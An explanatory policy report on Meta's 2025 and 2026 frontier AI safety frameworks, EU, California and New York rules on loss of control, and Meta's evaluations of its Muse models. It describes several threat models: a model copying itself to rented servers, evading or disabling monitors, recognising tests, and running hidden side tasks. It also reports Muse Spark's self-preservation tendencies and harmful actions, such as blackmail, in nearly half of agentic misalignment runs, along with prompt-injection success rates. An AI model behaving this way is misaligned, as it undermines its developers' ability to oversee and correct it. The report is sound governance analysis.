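Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, was among the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. In an October 2024 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he called such fears "complete B.S." He thought language models lacked basic elements of intelligence, such as persistent memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He also argued in interviews that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate.

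If LeCun was right, a threshold for models that seize control would have guarded against a remote risk. His argument applies less well to smaller failures, because a model could copy itself while trying to finish a programming job without any wish to dominate. LeCun was a senior figure at Meta and held this view publicly, but his statements do not show that he influenced the framework.

Zuckerberg's views are more relevant, and they changed. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him saying that, as developers approach real superintelligence, "there's a whole different set of safety concerns". He also mentioned competitors, and expected Meta to keep publishing some of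 its work and withholding some. These remarks are hard to reconcile with a settled belief that openness is always safer, although Meta did not revise its framework for another eight months.

Zuckerberg sets out his position in most detail in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated 10 August 2026. He argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone. He would rather give everyone an AI agent that serves their own goals, and have these agents check one another as competitors do in an economy. He says "the most dangerous scenario" is one in which leading developers train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

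On that theory, an autonomy threshold that kept a powerful model inside the company could make the world less safe. A company could therefore oppose such a threshold on principle, without a commercial motive. The theory is a weaker argument for publishing weights, because a company can give billions of people access to a closed model through an app.

The essay does address misalignment. Zuckerberg reasons that people will not adopt personal agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But a model that concealed its aims could win trust it didn't deserve and become very popular. The agents would also be poor checks on one another if most were copies of one model with the same fault. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this second problem, because he wants several developers to offer models with different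 values.

He is more cautious about AI that improves itself. He accepts that one such system could gain more effective computing power than everyone else combined, and he wants developers to watch its objectives carefully and coordinate if it shows signs of harmful behaviour. He believes that letting an AI system direct its own goals is not inherently harmful as long as people retain the balance of power. His main remedy is to devote most computing capacity to people's own goals. He does not propose a level of autonomy at which a developer should withhold a model's weights.

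Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter and faster than people. Fortune (2026) reports that he pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies. His question concerns the weakest part of the essay, because a balance among agents protects people only if users can direct their agents, so it would not protect them if users lost control.

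Zuckerberg published the essay 18 months after the 2025 framework, and after Meta had added loss of control, so it is limited evidence about that framework. The 2024 letter is better evidence of what he believed when Meta was preparing it.

Critics have proposed commercial motives. One wrote in an opinion article for The Hill that for Meta, open-source AI "means taking no responsibility for what goes wrong". The Center for AI Policy warned that profit and prestige tempt companies to rush out products, and that US law at the time did not require Meta to keep its promises. Nolan suggests that Meta's renewed enthusiasm for open weights in August 2026 may have been an attempt to regain momentum after its models fell behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Openness also set Meta apart from those companies and gave it a political argument for government support.

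PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for its computing. The omission shows how Zuckerberg chose to present the company, but it is weak evidence of why Meta left self-copying out of a safety policy.

TIME reports that Zuckerberg made a similar charge against closed developers in a 2024 letter, suggesting that their warnings about open models might stem from their business of selling access. Both sides have an obvious commercial interest in their own position, so that interest is a poor guide to which is right. Commercial interest also doesn't explain why Meta adopted some firm misuse limits, since a company that wanted as few obstacles to open release as possible would have avoided those too.

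### How far the record supports each explanation

The companies' rules for which risks to include have the clearest support in their own statements, but these rules explain only part of the gap. They account well for the absence of self-copying, which both Meta and OpenAI set aside as insufficiently understood. They are a poor explanation for Meta's omission of automated AI research, because OpenAI included it under stricter criteria. Meta's preference for starting from named catastrophes, a choice of method that it relaxed in 2026, explains that omission better.

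OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement because the models were weak. But weakness doesn't explain why Meta's framework left out a criterion, since the framework covered other abilities that Meta's models also lacked.

Zuckerberg had said before the framework that he believed openness reduces unintentional harm, and the framework's scope is consistent with that belief. Any influence on the framework from this belief, LeCun or Meta's commercial interests remains conjecture. The veto argument is correct that many autonomy thresholds would block an open release once a model crossed them, but only incentives and timing suggest that this is why Meta had no such threshold.

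## Does the law now require open-weight developers to assess loss of control?

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks whether or not they publish the weights, and the official code of practice lists loss of control as one of those risks. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model evading control. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws apply only above certain levels of capability or training computation, so they exclude many open-weight models. China's official guidance on loss of control and on open models is not binding.

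### Where the EU's open-source exemption ends

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text from July 2026, exempts providers of open-source models from two of these duties, which are keeping technical documentation for regulators and giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Developers who qualify still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

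The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk, and the European Commission can designate others. Providers of these models must test them, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under *Recital 104*, an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to escape these duties.

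The duty to assess loss of control therefore depends more on a model's classification than on its licence. Under these provisions, developers of small models have no such duty, whether their models are open or closed.

OpenAI published gpt-oss three days after the duties began. If each of its processors performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate, the 2.1 million processor-hours of training for gpt-oss-120b come to:

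$$2.1\times10^{6}\times3{,}600\times4\times10^{14}\approx3\times10^{24}$$

That is about a third of the EU's figure. On this rough estimate, the Act did not presume that gpt-oss carried systemic risk, so OpenAI probably had no legal duty to assess whether people could lose control of it.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

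The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It says this could result from misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement or resistance to changes in a model's goals. The Code covers the matters that Meta's 2025 framework left out.

Signatories must write scenarios for each risk, test the model and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. For the four named risks, they must also define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. They can use another kind of criterion only for other risks. A signatory therefore can't use immature science as a reason to set no threshold for loss of control, although it doesn't need a separate threshold for self-copying. The loss-of-control tiers OpenAI published in May 2026 follow this pattern.

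The Code is less strict about propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave. Signatories may include them in their tiers but don't have to, so a developer could set a threshold for a model's ability to evade monitoring without limiting how often it tries to.

Under Meta's 2025 rule, the hypothetical model that copied itself to a rented server in 3 out of 100 runs would have been rated moderate. If the model carried systemic risk, a signatory would have to consider the copying when it assessed loss of control. The signatory could still publish the weights if it found the risk acceptable under its own criteria and justified that finding to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

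### How the Code treats open releases

The Code treats a developer's release strategy, and how easily attackers can remove a model's safeguards, as possible sources of risk, but it doesn't prohibit open release or set a separate threshold for it. Safeguards must suit the planned form of release and be sufficiently robust to attacks such as fine-tuning. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the developer's scenarios. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is one way to meet that standard for misuse.

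Signatories also need a safety margin that allows for improvements in capability after the assessment and for people bypassing the safeguards. This matters most for open weights, which the developer can't withdraw, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

Some provisions are easier to meet with open weights. Publishing the weights is an accepted way to give outside evaluators access after release, and it ends the duty to protect the weights against theft. That duty never applies to a model less capable than one that people can already download. Until they release any other model, developers must have security measures that guard against the model copying itself out, such as running it in an isolated environment.

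Monitoring after release is harder. The Code suggests watching software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of how people use a model. Developers can do this without access to users' computers, but it would not reliably reveal a copy misbehaving on a private server.

A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and the Code counts self-exfiltration as such a breach. It defines this as the transfer of weights out of "secure storage" by the model itself or an unauthorised person. The definition suits a closed model that escapes from its developer's network, but it fits poorly when a published model copies itself from one user's server to another, because the weights were already public. Harm from the copies could still be reportable.

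### Who signed, and what Meta must still do

Several companies that publish weights have signed the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), including Mistral AI, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and IBM. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and NVIDIA are not on the list of signatories, and TechInformed noted that no Chinese developer was among the first to sign.

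Mistral has signed the Code, but METR found no published framework from the company in December 2025. If Mistral releases a model with systemic risk, the Code requires it to have a framework that covers loss of control and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The public might see much less, because signatories have to publish summaries only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

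Meta declined to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, but Euronews (2025) reported that the company still had to comply with the Act. A company that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

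The Act's binding articles require Meta to assess systemic risks but do not name loss of control. Recital 110, which guides their interpretation, mentions unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves. The Commission has also endorsed a code that requires every signatory to assess loss of control. Meta could argue that a particular model poses little risk of loss of control, but it would struggle to defend an assessment that ignored the subject. Meta's own framework has included loss of control since April 2026.

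These duties could apply to some of Meta's recent models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without having decided whether to publish its weights. According to TechCentral.ie, Meta later published Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. If any of these models carries systemic risk, Meta must assess that risk whether or not it publishes the weights.

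The Act also covers developers outside the EU that place models on the EU market. DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore have the same duties as Meta, even though neither signed the Code.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

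SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyber attack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
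- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Loss of control therefore counts, but only if it could lead to harm on that scale. The word "user" means that a downloaded copy of an open-weight model can qualify if it escapes the control of the person running it.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both before releasing a model. It must also cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. A framework limited to cyber attacks and weapons, like Meta's in 2025, would omit part of what the law defines as catastrophic risk. But the law lets the company choose its own thresholds and doesn't forbid any release.

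The law has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases the model.

SB 53 also limits how developers can argue that a model adds little marginal risk. A developer can disregard the danger from information only if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. So it can't disregard dangerous instructions merely because another company's open model already supplies them.

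A large developer's open-weight model can fall far below the law's computing threshold. By the rough estimate above, gpt-oss-120b used about 3% of the computation needed to qualify as a frontier model in California, so OpenAI's duties for its larger models would not extend to a release of that size. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

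### Where New York differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same wording as California's law on models that evade control, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. In both states, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

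Governor Kathy Hochul's signing statement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows developers to explain the limits of their knowledge when they report an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party has changed. This is sensible, but it means that a report on such a model may reveal little about why the model escaped control.

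### China's guidance

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. This government-backed document is separate from the framework that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory issued two months earlier. Framework 2.0 warns that faults in open models can spread to products built on them and that criminals can adapt these models for harmful purposes. It also treats loss of human control over AI as a risk to prevent.

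The framework is guidance and sets no penalties. It may influence later standards, but it does not legally require DeepSeek or Alibaba to test for loss of control before publishing a model.

### What authorities can enforce after release

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says these powers include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls. TechCentral.ie reports a maximum fine of 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

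A recall could stop a developer from distributing a model but would not affect copies already downloaded, so the fine is the stronger deterrent for a large company. For Meta, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $7 billion, based on its advertising income in one quarter of 2026.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, for instance if it fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. That maximum equals about two minutes of Meta's advertising revenue. The law makes developers' published promises enforceable, which partly addresses the Center for AI Policy's complaint that nothing obliged Meta to keep its promises. The New York bill caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither state's law provides for a recall, and neither covers someone who runs or adapts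 a downloaded model without training a frontier model.

According to *All Governances Papers* by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, a further obstacle is that policymakers lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of loss of control, even though the term appears in SB 53 and the EU Code. SB 53, for example, doesn't define "evading the control", so a developer and a prosecutor could disagree about whether a model had evaded control if it copied itself but obeyed every later instruction.

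In late 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only a few months, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. California must publish summaries of safety incidents starting from 1 January 2027. By the same date, its technology department must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model, after considering input from open-source developers and others.

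## What did Meta's 2026 framework change, and how was it applied to open models?

On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced its 2025 policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which added loss of control to the cyber, chemical and biological risks already covered. The new policy makes it easier for a model to count as dangerous, but also lets Meta go ahead with a dangerous model once it has validated safeguards. Meta has since published the weights of two models, Muse Glimmer and the larger Muse Spark Open. It inferred Muse Glimmer's loss-of-control rating from that of a closed model. It promised a full evaluation report for Muse Spark Open, but searches after the launch did not find one.

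### What became stricter and what became looser

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the revised framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is true of the ratings and reporting rules, but less true of what Meta must do after it rates a model.

| Part of the policy | 2025 | 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Cyber, chemical and biological | Adds loss of control | Stricter |
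| High risk | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release could "substantially contribute" to a scenario | Much the same |
| Critical risk | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk | Also applies if further development could substantially contribute to a scenario | Stricter |
| Response to high risk | Do not release | Deploy once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Looser wording, similar condition |
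| Response to critical risk | Stop development | Develop with safeguards | Looser |
| Models covered | Those more capable than the most advanced existing models | Those likely to set a new high for Meta or the industry in a risk domain, those comparable to a model already found dangerous, and those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Broader |
| Published reports | No defined criteria | A report for each frontier release, closed or open | Stricter |

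In the change log, Meta describes "substantially contribute" as the new main standard for both the high and the critical level. A model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor" in an outcome, which is a lower bar than uniquely enabling it. This changes little for the high level, because significant uplift was already enough in 2025.

The critical level changed more. In 2025 it depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe would be impossible without it. That test remains, but a model can now also be critical if it is dangerous before release. For chemical and biological risks, Meta's examples of this danger are stolen weights, use inside the company and the model's own autonomy.

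Under Meta's first framework, the "do not release" rule applied only until safeguards could "reduce risk to moderate levels", Tom's Guide reported at the time in *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. The 2026 version sets the same target but changes when Meta assigns the rating. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk now rate the model before Meta adds safeguards, and Meta then assesses the risk that remains. A high rating now means that the model needs safeguards, rather than that Meta cannot release it in its current form.

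Replacing "stop" is the clearer concession, but the framework is inconsistent about how large it is. The table of thresholds allows Meta to continue developing a critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase Meta does not define. The accompanying text is stricter. It requires safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate, and Meta accepts that the necessary limits on access to the weights are "functionally incompatible with continued active development". Meta would therefore have to pause development under the text, at least for a time, but might not have to under the table.

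The criteria for some of the listed outcomes also became easier to meet. In 2025, the first cyber outcome involved an attack on a network that followed best security practice. It now also covers networks with security typical of their kind, provided the attack causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The second chemical and biological outcome now includes high-impact chemical weapons as well as biological ones.

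Meta also set numerical rules for cybersecurity, after avoiding numbers in its 2025 framework. A model gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk moderate or lower. If it solves at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk high and will not deploy it until it has been tested on harder tasks, such as breaking into a realistic company network without triggering an alert.

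Meta only partly changed its baseline. The baseline for the revised "net new" criterion excludes help from general-purpose AI, which should prevent one model's release from being used to justify the next. But Meta still lets the control group in an uplift study use existing AI models. If those models already give novices most of the help they need, the study could find that a new model adds little.

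### The two loss-of-control outcomes

Meta counts a situation as loss of control only if people have no feasible way to regain control and the AI systems involved could have a significant effect on the world. It chose two outcomes in this domain because it found that many different paths to loss of control involve the same failures.

The first outcome is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment. This could happen if AI systems sped up AI research so much that new abilities appeared faster than evaluators could test for them. It could also happen if a model recognised tests and behaved differently in them, so that good results no longer predicted good behaviour in use.

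The second outcome is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation. A model might disable or corrupt the monitoring software, or leave it intact but adjust its visible behaviour so that nothing looks wrong. Meta lists these as separate scenarios because the first takes technical skill at interfering with systems and the second takes skill at appearing compliant.

Neither outcome requires a malicious person. In 2025, Meta treated a model that misled its evaluators only as a source of error. Under the 2026 framework, misleading them well enough is itself a reason to rate the model high or critical.

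### How the assessment works

Meta tests for loss of control in two stages. The first, which it calls a capability checkpoint, uses fairly simple tasks to check whether a model has the minimum ability needed. A model that meets none of the checkpoints is rated moderate or lower and requires no specific safeguards. A model that meets any of them moves to harder and more realistic tests.

| Danger | Checkpoint | Harder test |
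|---|---|---|
| AI research outpaces evaluation | Consistently completes software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more | Does the research work of a senior engineer at Meta, or substantially accelerates AI progress |
| Tests stop predicting behaviour | Changes its performance on chosen tests when the evaluator sets up a situation designed to bring this out | Recognises a test and adapts its answers consistently without monitors noticing |
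| Monitoring fails | Carries out a conflicting side task while still doing its main task well | Identifies the monitor, then evades or disables it without detection |

For the third row, for example, an evaluator might ask a model to repair a payroll program and also to secretly copy a file of passwords. The model meets the checkpoint if it does both and repairs the program nearly as well as it did when that was its only task. In the harder version, the evaluator adds a monitor for suspicious actions, and the model has to find out how the monitor works and get past it.

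The two harder tests of evasion are met if Meta cannot rule out with reasonable confidence that the model can evade detection. This rule is sensible because successful evasion would leave no trace. If a model appears able to contribute substantially to a scenario, Meta does more threat modelling and writes safety cases to decide between high and critical.

To recognise "substantially accelerating" progress, Meta would look for a model that achieves near-maximum scores on at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields, such as mathematics and science, within six months of the benchmarks' publication. This criterion is checkable, but high scores on new benchmarks are only an indirect sign that AI systems are speeding up research.

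These tests all measure ability. For models that reach the checkpoints, Meta adds tests of propensity. Its two published example limits are a score of at least 40% on MASK, the honesty benchmark that xAI also used, and a score of at most 50% on an agentic misalignment test.

In MASK, evaluators first ask a model neutral questions to establish what it appears to believe, then give it a reason to say something else, such as a press officer's instructions to protect an employer's reputation. Higher scores are better. Meta's limit allows a model to lie in up to 60% of cases, which is looser than xAI's requirement that it lie in fewer than half.

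Agentic misalignment tests measure what a model does, not what it says. In the format Anthropic introduced in 2025, the model works as an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. It might discover that a manager plans to replace it and find information it could use to blackmail that manager. The score is the percentage of runs in which the model takes the harmful action, and Meta's limit is 50%.

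Meta calls the numerical limits illustrative and subject to revision, and it uses the results to inform a "holistic assessment" rather than as automatic vetoes. The limits also apply only to models capable enough to reach a checkpoint, so a weak model that lied constantly would not have to meet either one.

### Self-copying remains a topic for study

Meta lists two further failures of control without setting thresholds for them. One is a gradual loss of human oversight, as organisations come to depend on AI systems and their staff lose the skill to check the work. The other is a loss of containment, which includes a model copying its weights out of the company, acquiring money or computing power, and replicating itself. Meta believes these failures could be catastrophic but that the methods for evaluating them are not ready. It groups them with nuclear and radiological weapons and AI control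 of machinery such as drone swarms.

The hypothetical model that copied itself to a rented server in 3 out of 100 runs would have rated moderate under the 2025 framework. Under the 2026 framework, Meta would first check whether the model had reached a checkpoint, which it might have if it could finish long programming jobs. Meta would then examine its propensities, and someone reading the transcripts would be more likely to notice the copying. But copying is not one of the two outcomes, and 3% is far below a 50% limit, so the model would probably still rate moderate unless it also hid its actions from monitors.

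### Rules for models with open weights

Meta promises to train a model further in each relevant domain before publishing its weights, to estimate the most it could do. This improves on the assessment of Code World Model, for which Meta did no malicious fine-tuning. Meta also has to judge how well safeguards would withstand the attackers a release would expose them to, who can retrain an open-weight model but can only send prompts to a closed one.

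The cybersecurity section repeats the requirement and explains how it works. Evaluators test an open model with everything they would use for a closed one, such as hacking tools and supporting software, then retest it after fine-tuning. The loss-of-control section has no equivalent rule. The general requirement should still apply to abilities such as carrying out a hidden task, but nothing requires Meta to repeat the honesty and agentic misalignment tests on a fine-tuned copy, even though fine-tuning can change a model's propensities.

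The general rule could make it very hard to release the weights of a model with a high rating. For biological weapons, Meta gives an example of the refusals it expects. On a set of hazardous questions called BioTIER, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each typical attack. OpenAI cut gpt-oss's refusals to almost nothing with further training. If Meta requires its safeguards to withstand an attacker who can do the same, "deploy with mitigations" comes close to "do not release" for open weights, unless someone finds safeguards that survive retraining.

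### Muse Spark

Meta first applied the new framework to Muse Spark, a closed model that it launched in April 2026 to power its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the risks from loss of control and cybersecurity as moderate or lower. Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe, so it rated that risk as high without safeguards. It then added refusals, long-term monitoring of suspicious users and systems to detect persistent misuse, and judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower.

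The report compares Muse Spark with three closed models from other companies on tests related to loss of control. All figures are percentages except the AIRS-Bench scores, where 100 is the best human result.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | 15.8 | 18.6 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| AIRS-Bench | AI research tasks | 64.8 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.5 |
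| SHADE-Arena | Completing a hidden harmful task beside an assigned one | 8.8 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| GDM-Stealth | Ability to get around oversight | 39.8 | 14.3 | 18.0 | 61.0 |
| Prompted evaluation awareness | Recognising tests when asked | 42.9 | 43.8 | Not reported | 90.4 |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure (higher is better) | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions in simulated work (lower is better) | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

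Meta based its moderate rating mainly on Muse Spark's limitations. The model's research skills were too limited for the long, creative projects that might speed up AI development. It struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing its main task noticeably worse, and showed little sign of recognising and adapting to the constraints on it. The engineering scores support this assessment, since Muse Spark came last on both research benchmarks, though Meta suspected that Claude and Gemini had memorised some winning MLE-bench solutions. The concealment results are weaker support for the rating, because Muse Spark ranked second of four on both SHADE-Arena and GDM-Stealth, although its scores were low in absolute terms.

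Muse Spark's propensities varied by test. It was well within the limit on MASK. It never cheated on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and it deceived in 1.6% of cases on another benchmark. But it took harmful actions in 47.7% of the agentic misalignment runs, close to the limit of 50%. Meta acknowledged tendencies towards self-preservation and resistance to being discontinued, and described them as "within acceptable thresholds".

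That judgement depends heavily on Meta's threshold. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions in the same test, so a much lower limit was achievable. Meta adopted the framework on 7 April and announced it the next day with its safety report on Muse Spark, so it probably knew roughly how the model had scored when it chose 50%. This does not show that Meta fitted the limit to the result, but Meta gives no reason in the framework for choosing 50%, and Muse Spark would have failed a limit of 40%.

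Apollo Research, an outside tester, examined a near-final version of the model and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. The model often recognised a scenario as a trap and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. The framework lists recognising tests among the abilities that could lead to its first loss-of-control outcome.

In a follow-up, Meta found evidence that awareness of being evaluated had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the launch, and most were external tests whose materials were already public. On Meta's own tests of dangerous abilities, the model hardly ever mentioned being evaluated, and Meta found insufficient evidence that it was deliberately underperforming. These findings support the ability results fairly well, but they give weaker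 support to the propensity results, because Meta saw some awareness in its alignment tests and a model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The real rate of harmful actions could therefore be higher than 47.7%.

Any such follow-up is also limited, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Meta concedes in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

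Meta assessed later versions separately. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that a version in which several agents work on a problem together kept the same risk levels. In April, Meta had described attacks through tools connected to a user's account as a future concern, because Meta AI did not yet offer such connections. Malicious instructions hidden in material the model read had succeeded in 11.7% of one benchmark's tests, compared with at most 3% for the three other models. The next release, described in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, changed the setting more than the multi-agent version had, because outside developers could use the model through an API and connect it to tools.

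### Muse Glimmer

In August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta had distilled it from Muse Spark, which means it trained the smaller model to reproduce the larger one's behaviour. It designed Muse Glimmer as an agent that plans, uses tools and recovers from errors while running offline on a consumer's computer.

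Unsloth, a company that distributes compressed versions of open models, reproduces Meta's model card on its page *Muse Glimmer 30B*. According to the card, Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework's commitments on testing and reporting therefore did not apply, but Meta assessed the model anyway "as a matter of prudence".

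That assessment included tests of chemical and biological ability. Glimmer scored 37% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, for example, compared with 43.5% for Google's Gemma 4 and 48% for Kimi K3, a much larger open model. It also rated moderate or lower on Meta's tests of the obstacles that stop people from making weapons. Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0, which had rated moderate or lower in both domains, because Glimmer was "broadly weaker".

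The inference is reasonable for ability, because if Muse Spark could not carry out AI research unaided or evade a monitor, a weaker model made from it probably can't either. Meta also considers loss of control about equally likely with any type of deployment, so on that view it doesn't matter that the original rating was for a closed service. Glimmer solved 76% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which shows some skill at independent programming but does not show that it could handle the two-hour tasks in the first checkpoint.

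The inference is much weaker for propensity. Being less capable does not make a model more honest or less inclined to resist shutdown. Distillation might pass on Muse Spark's tendencies, and the additional safety training might reduce them, but finding out requires testing Glimmer. If it inherited Muse Spark's behaviour in the agentic misalignment test, it would take harmful actions in nearly half the runs. Meta's card for Glimmer reports no MASK or agentic misalignment score. The card's two safety benchmarks measure whether the model discloses private information inappropriately and whether malicious instructions can hijack it. The hijacking succeeded in 28.4% of tests.

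Meta trained Glimmer to seek confirmation before irreversible actions and to stay within the limits set by the software around it. Meta also recommends that developers add safeguards, such as asking a person to approve consequential steps. These are sensible measures for an agent, but Meta cannot require anyone who downloads the model to use them.

The card also shows that Meta still made comparisons with other open models after the baseline changed. Meta argued that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new chemical or biological threats partly because larger open-weight models were more capable. It also based the decision on its own tests of the obstacles to making weapons.

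### Muse Spark Open

Meta announced in August that it would publish the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The weights appeared on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta built the model for programming and other long tasks. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it, so an individual who can afford them could use it without a cloud provider.

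Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) briefly describes the safety assessment. It says that the model met the thresholds Meta's framework requires for release, and that Meta gave it additional safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing SiliconANGLE, reports that this training was meant to suit use outside the controls of Meta's own services.

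The announcement contains no loss-of-control rating and no score for honesty or agentic misalignment. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". Searches did not find that report, but they did find that Meta had linked to a separate document on its benchmark methods. In the April framework, Meta had promised a preparedness report for each frontier release "in a timely manner", and had listed a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that requires an update. Because Meta set no deadline, a delay of some weeks does not clearly break the promise. But outsiders cannot use a report that comes out after the weights to challenge the decision to publish them.

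It is also unclear which thresholds the model met. The announcement refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", not the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and does not explain how the two are related. If only the name changed, the April limits presumably applied.

The report would need to explain chemical and biological risk in the most detail. Muse Spark 1.0 rated high in that domain without safeguards, and Meta reduced the risk partly by monitoring users, which it can't do for downloaded copies. For version 1.2, a later model in the same series, additional training may have reduced hazardous knowledge, or Meta may have judged that the model's refusals would withstand fine-tuning. Research on earlier open models gives reason to doubt that refusals do, so the evidence for such a judgement would matter a great deal.

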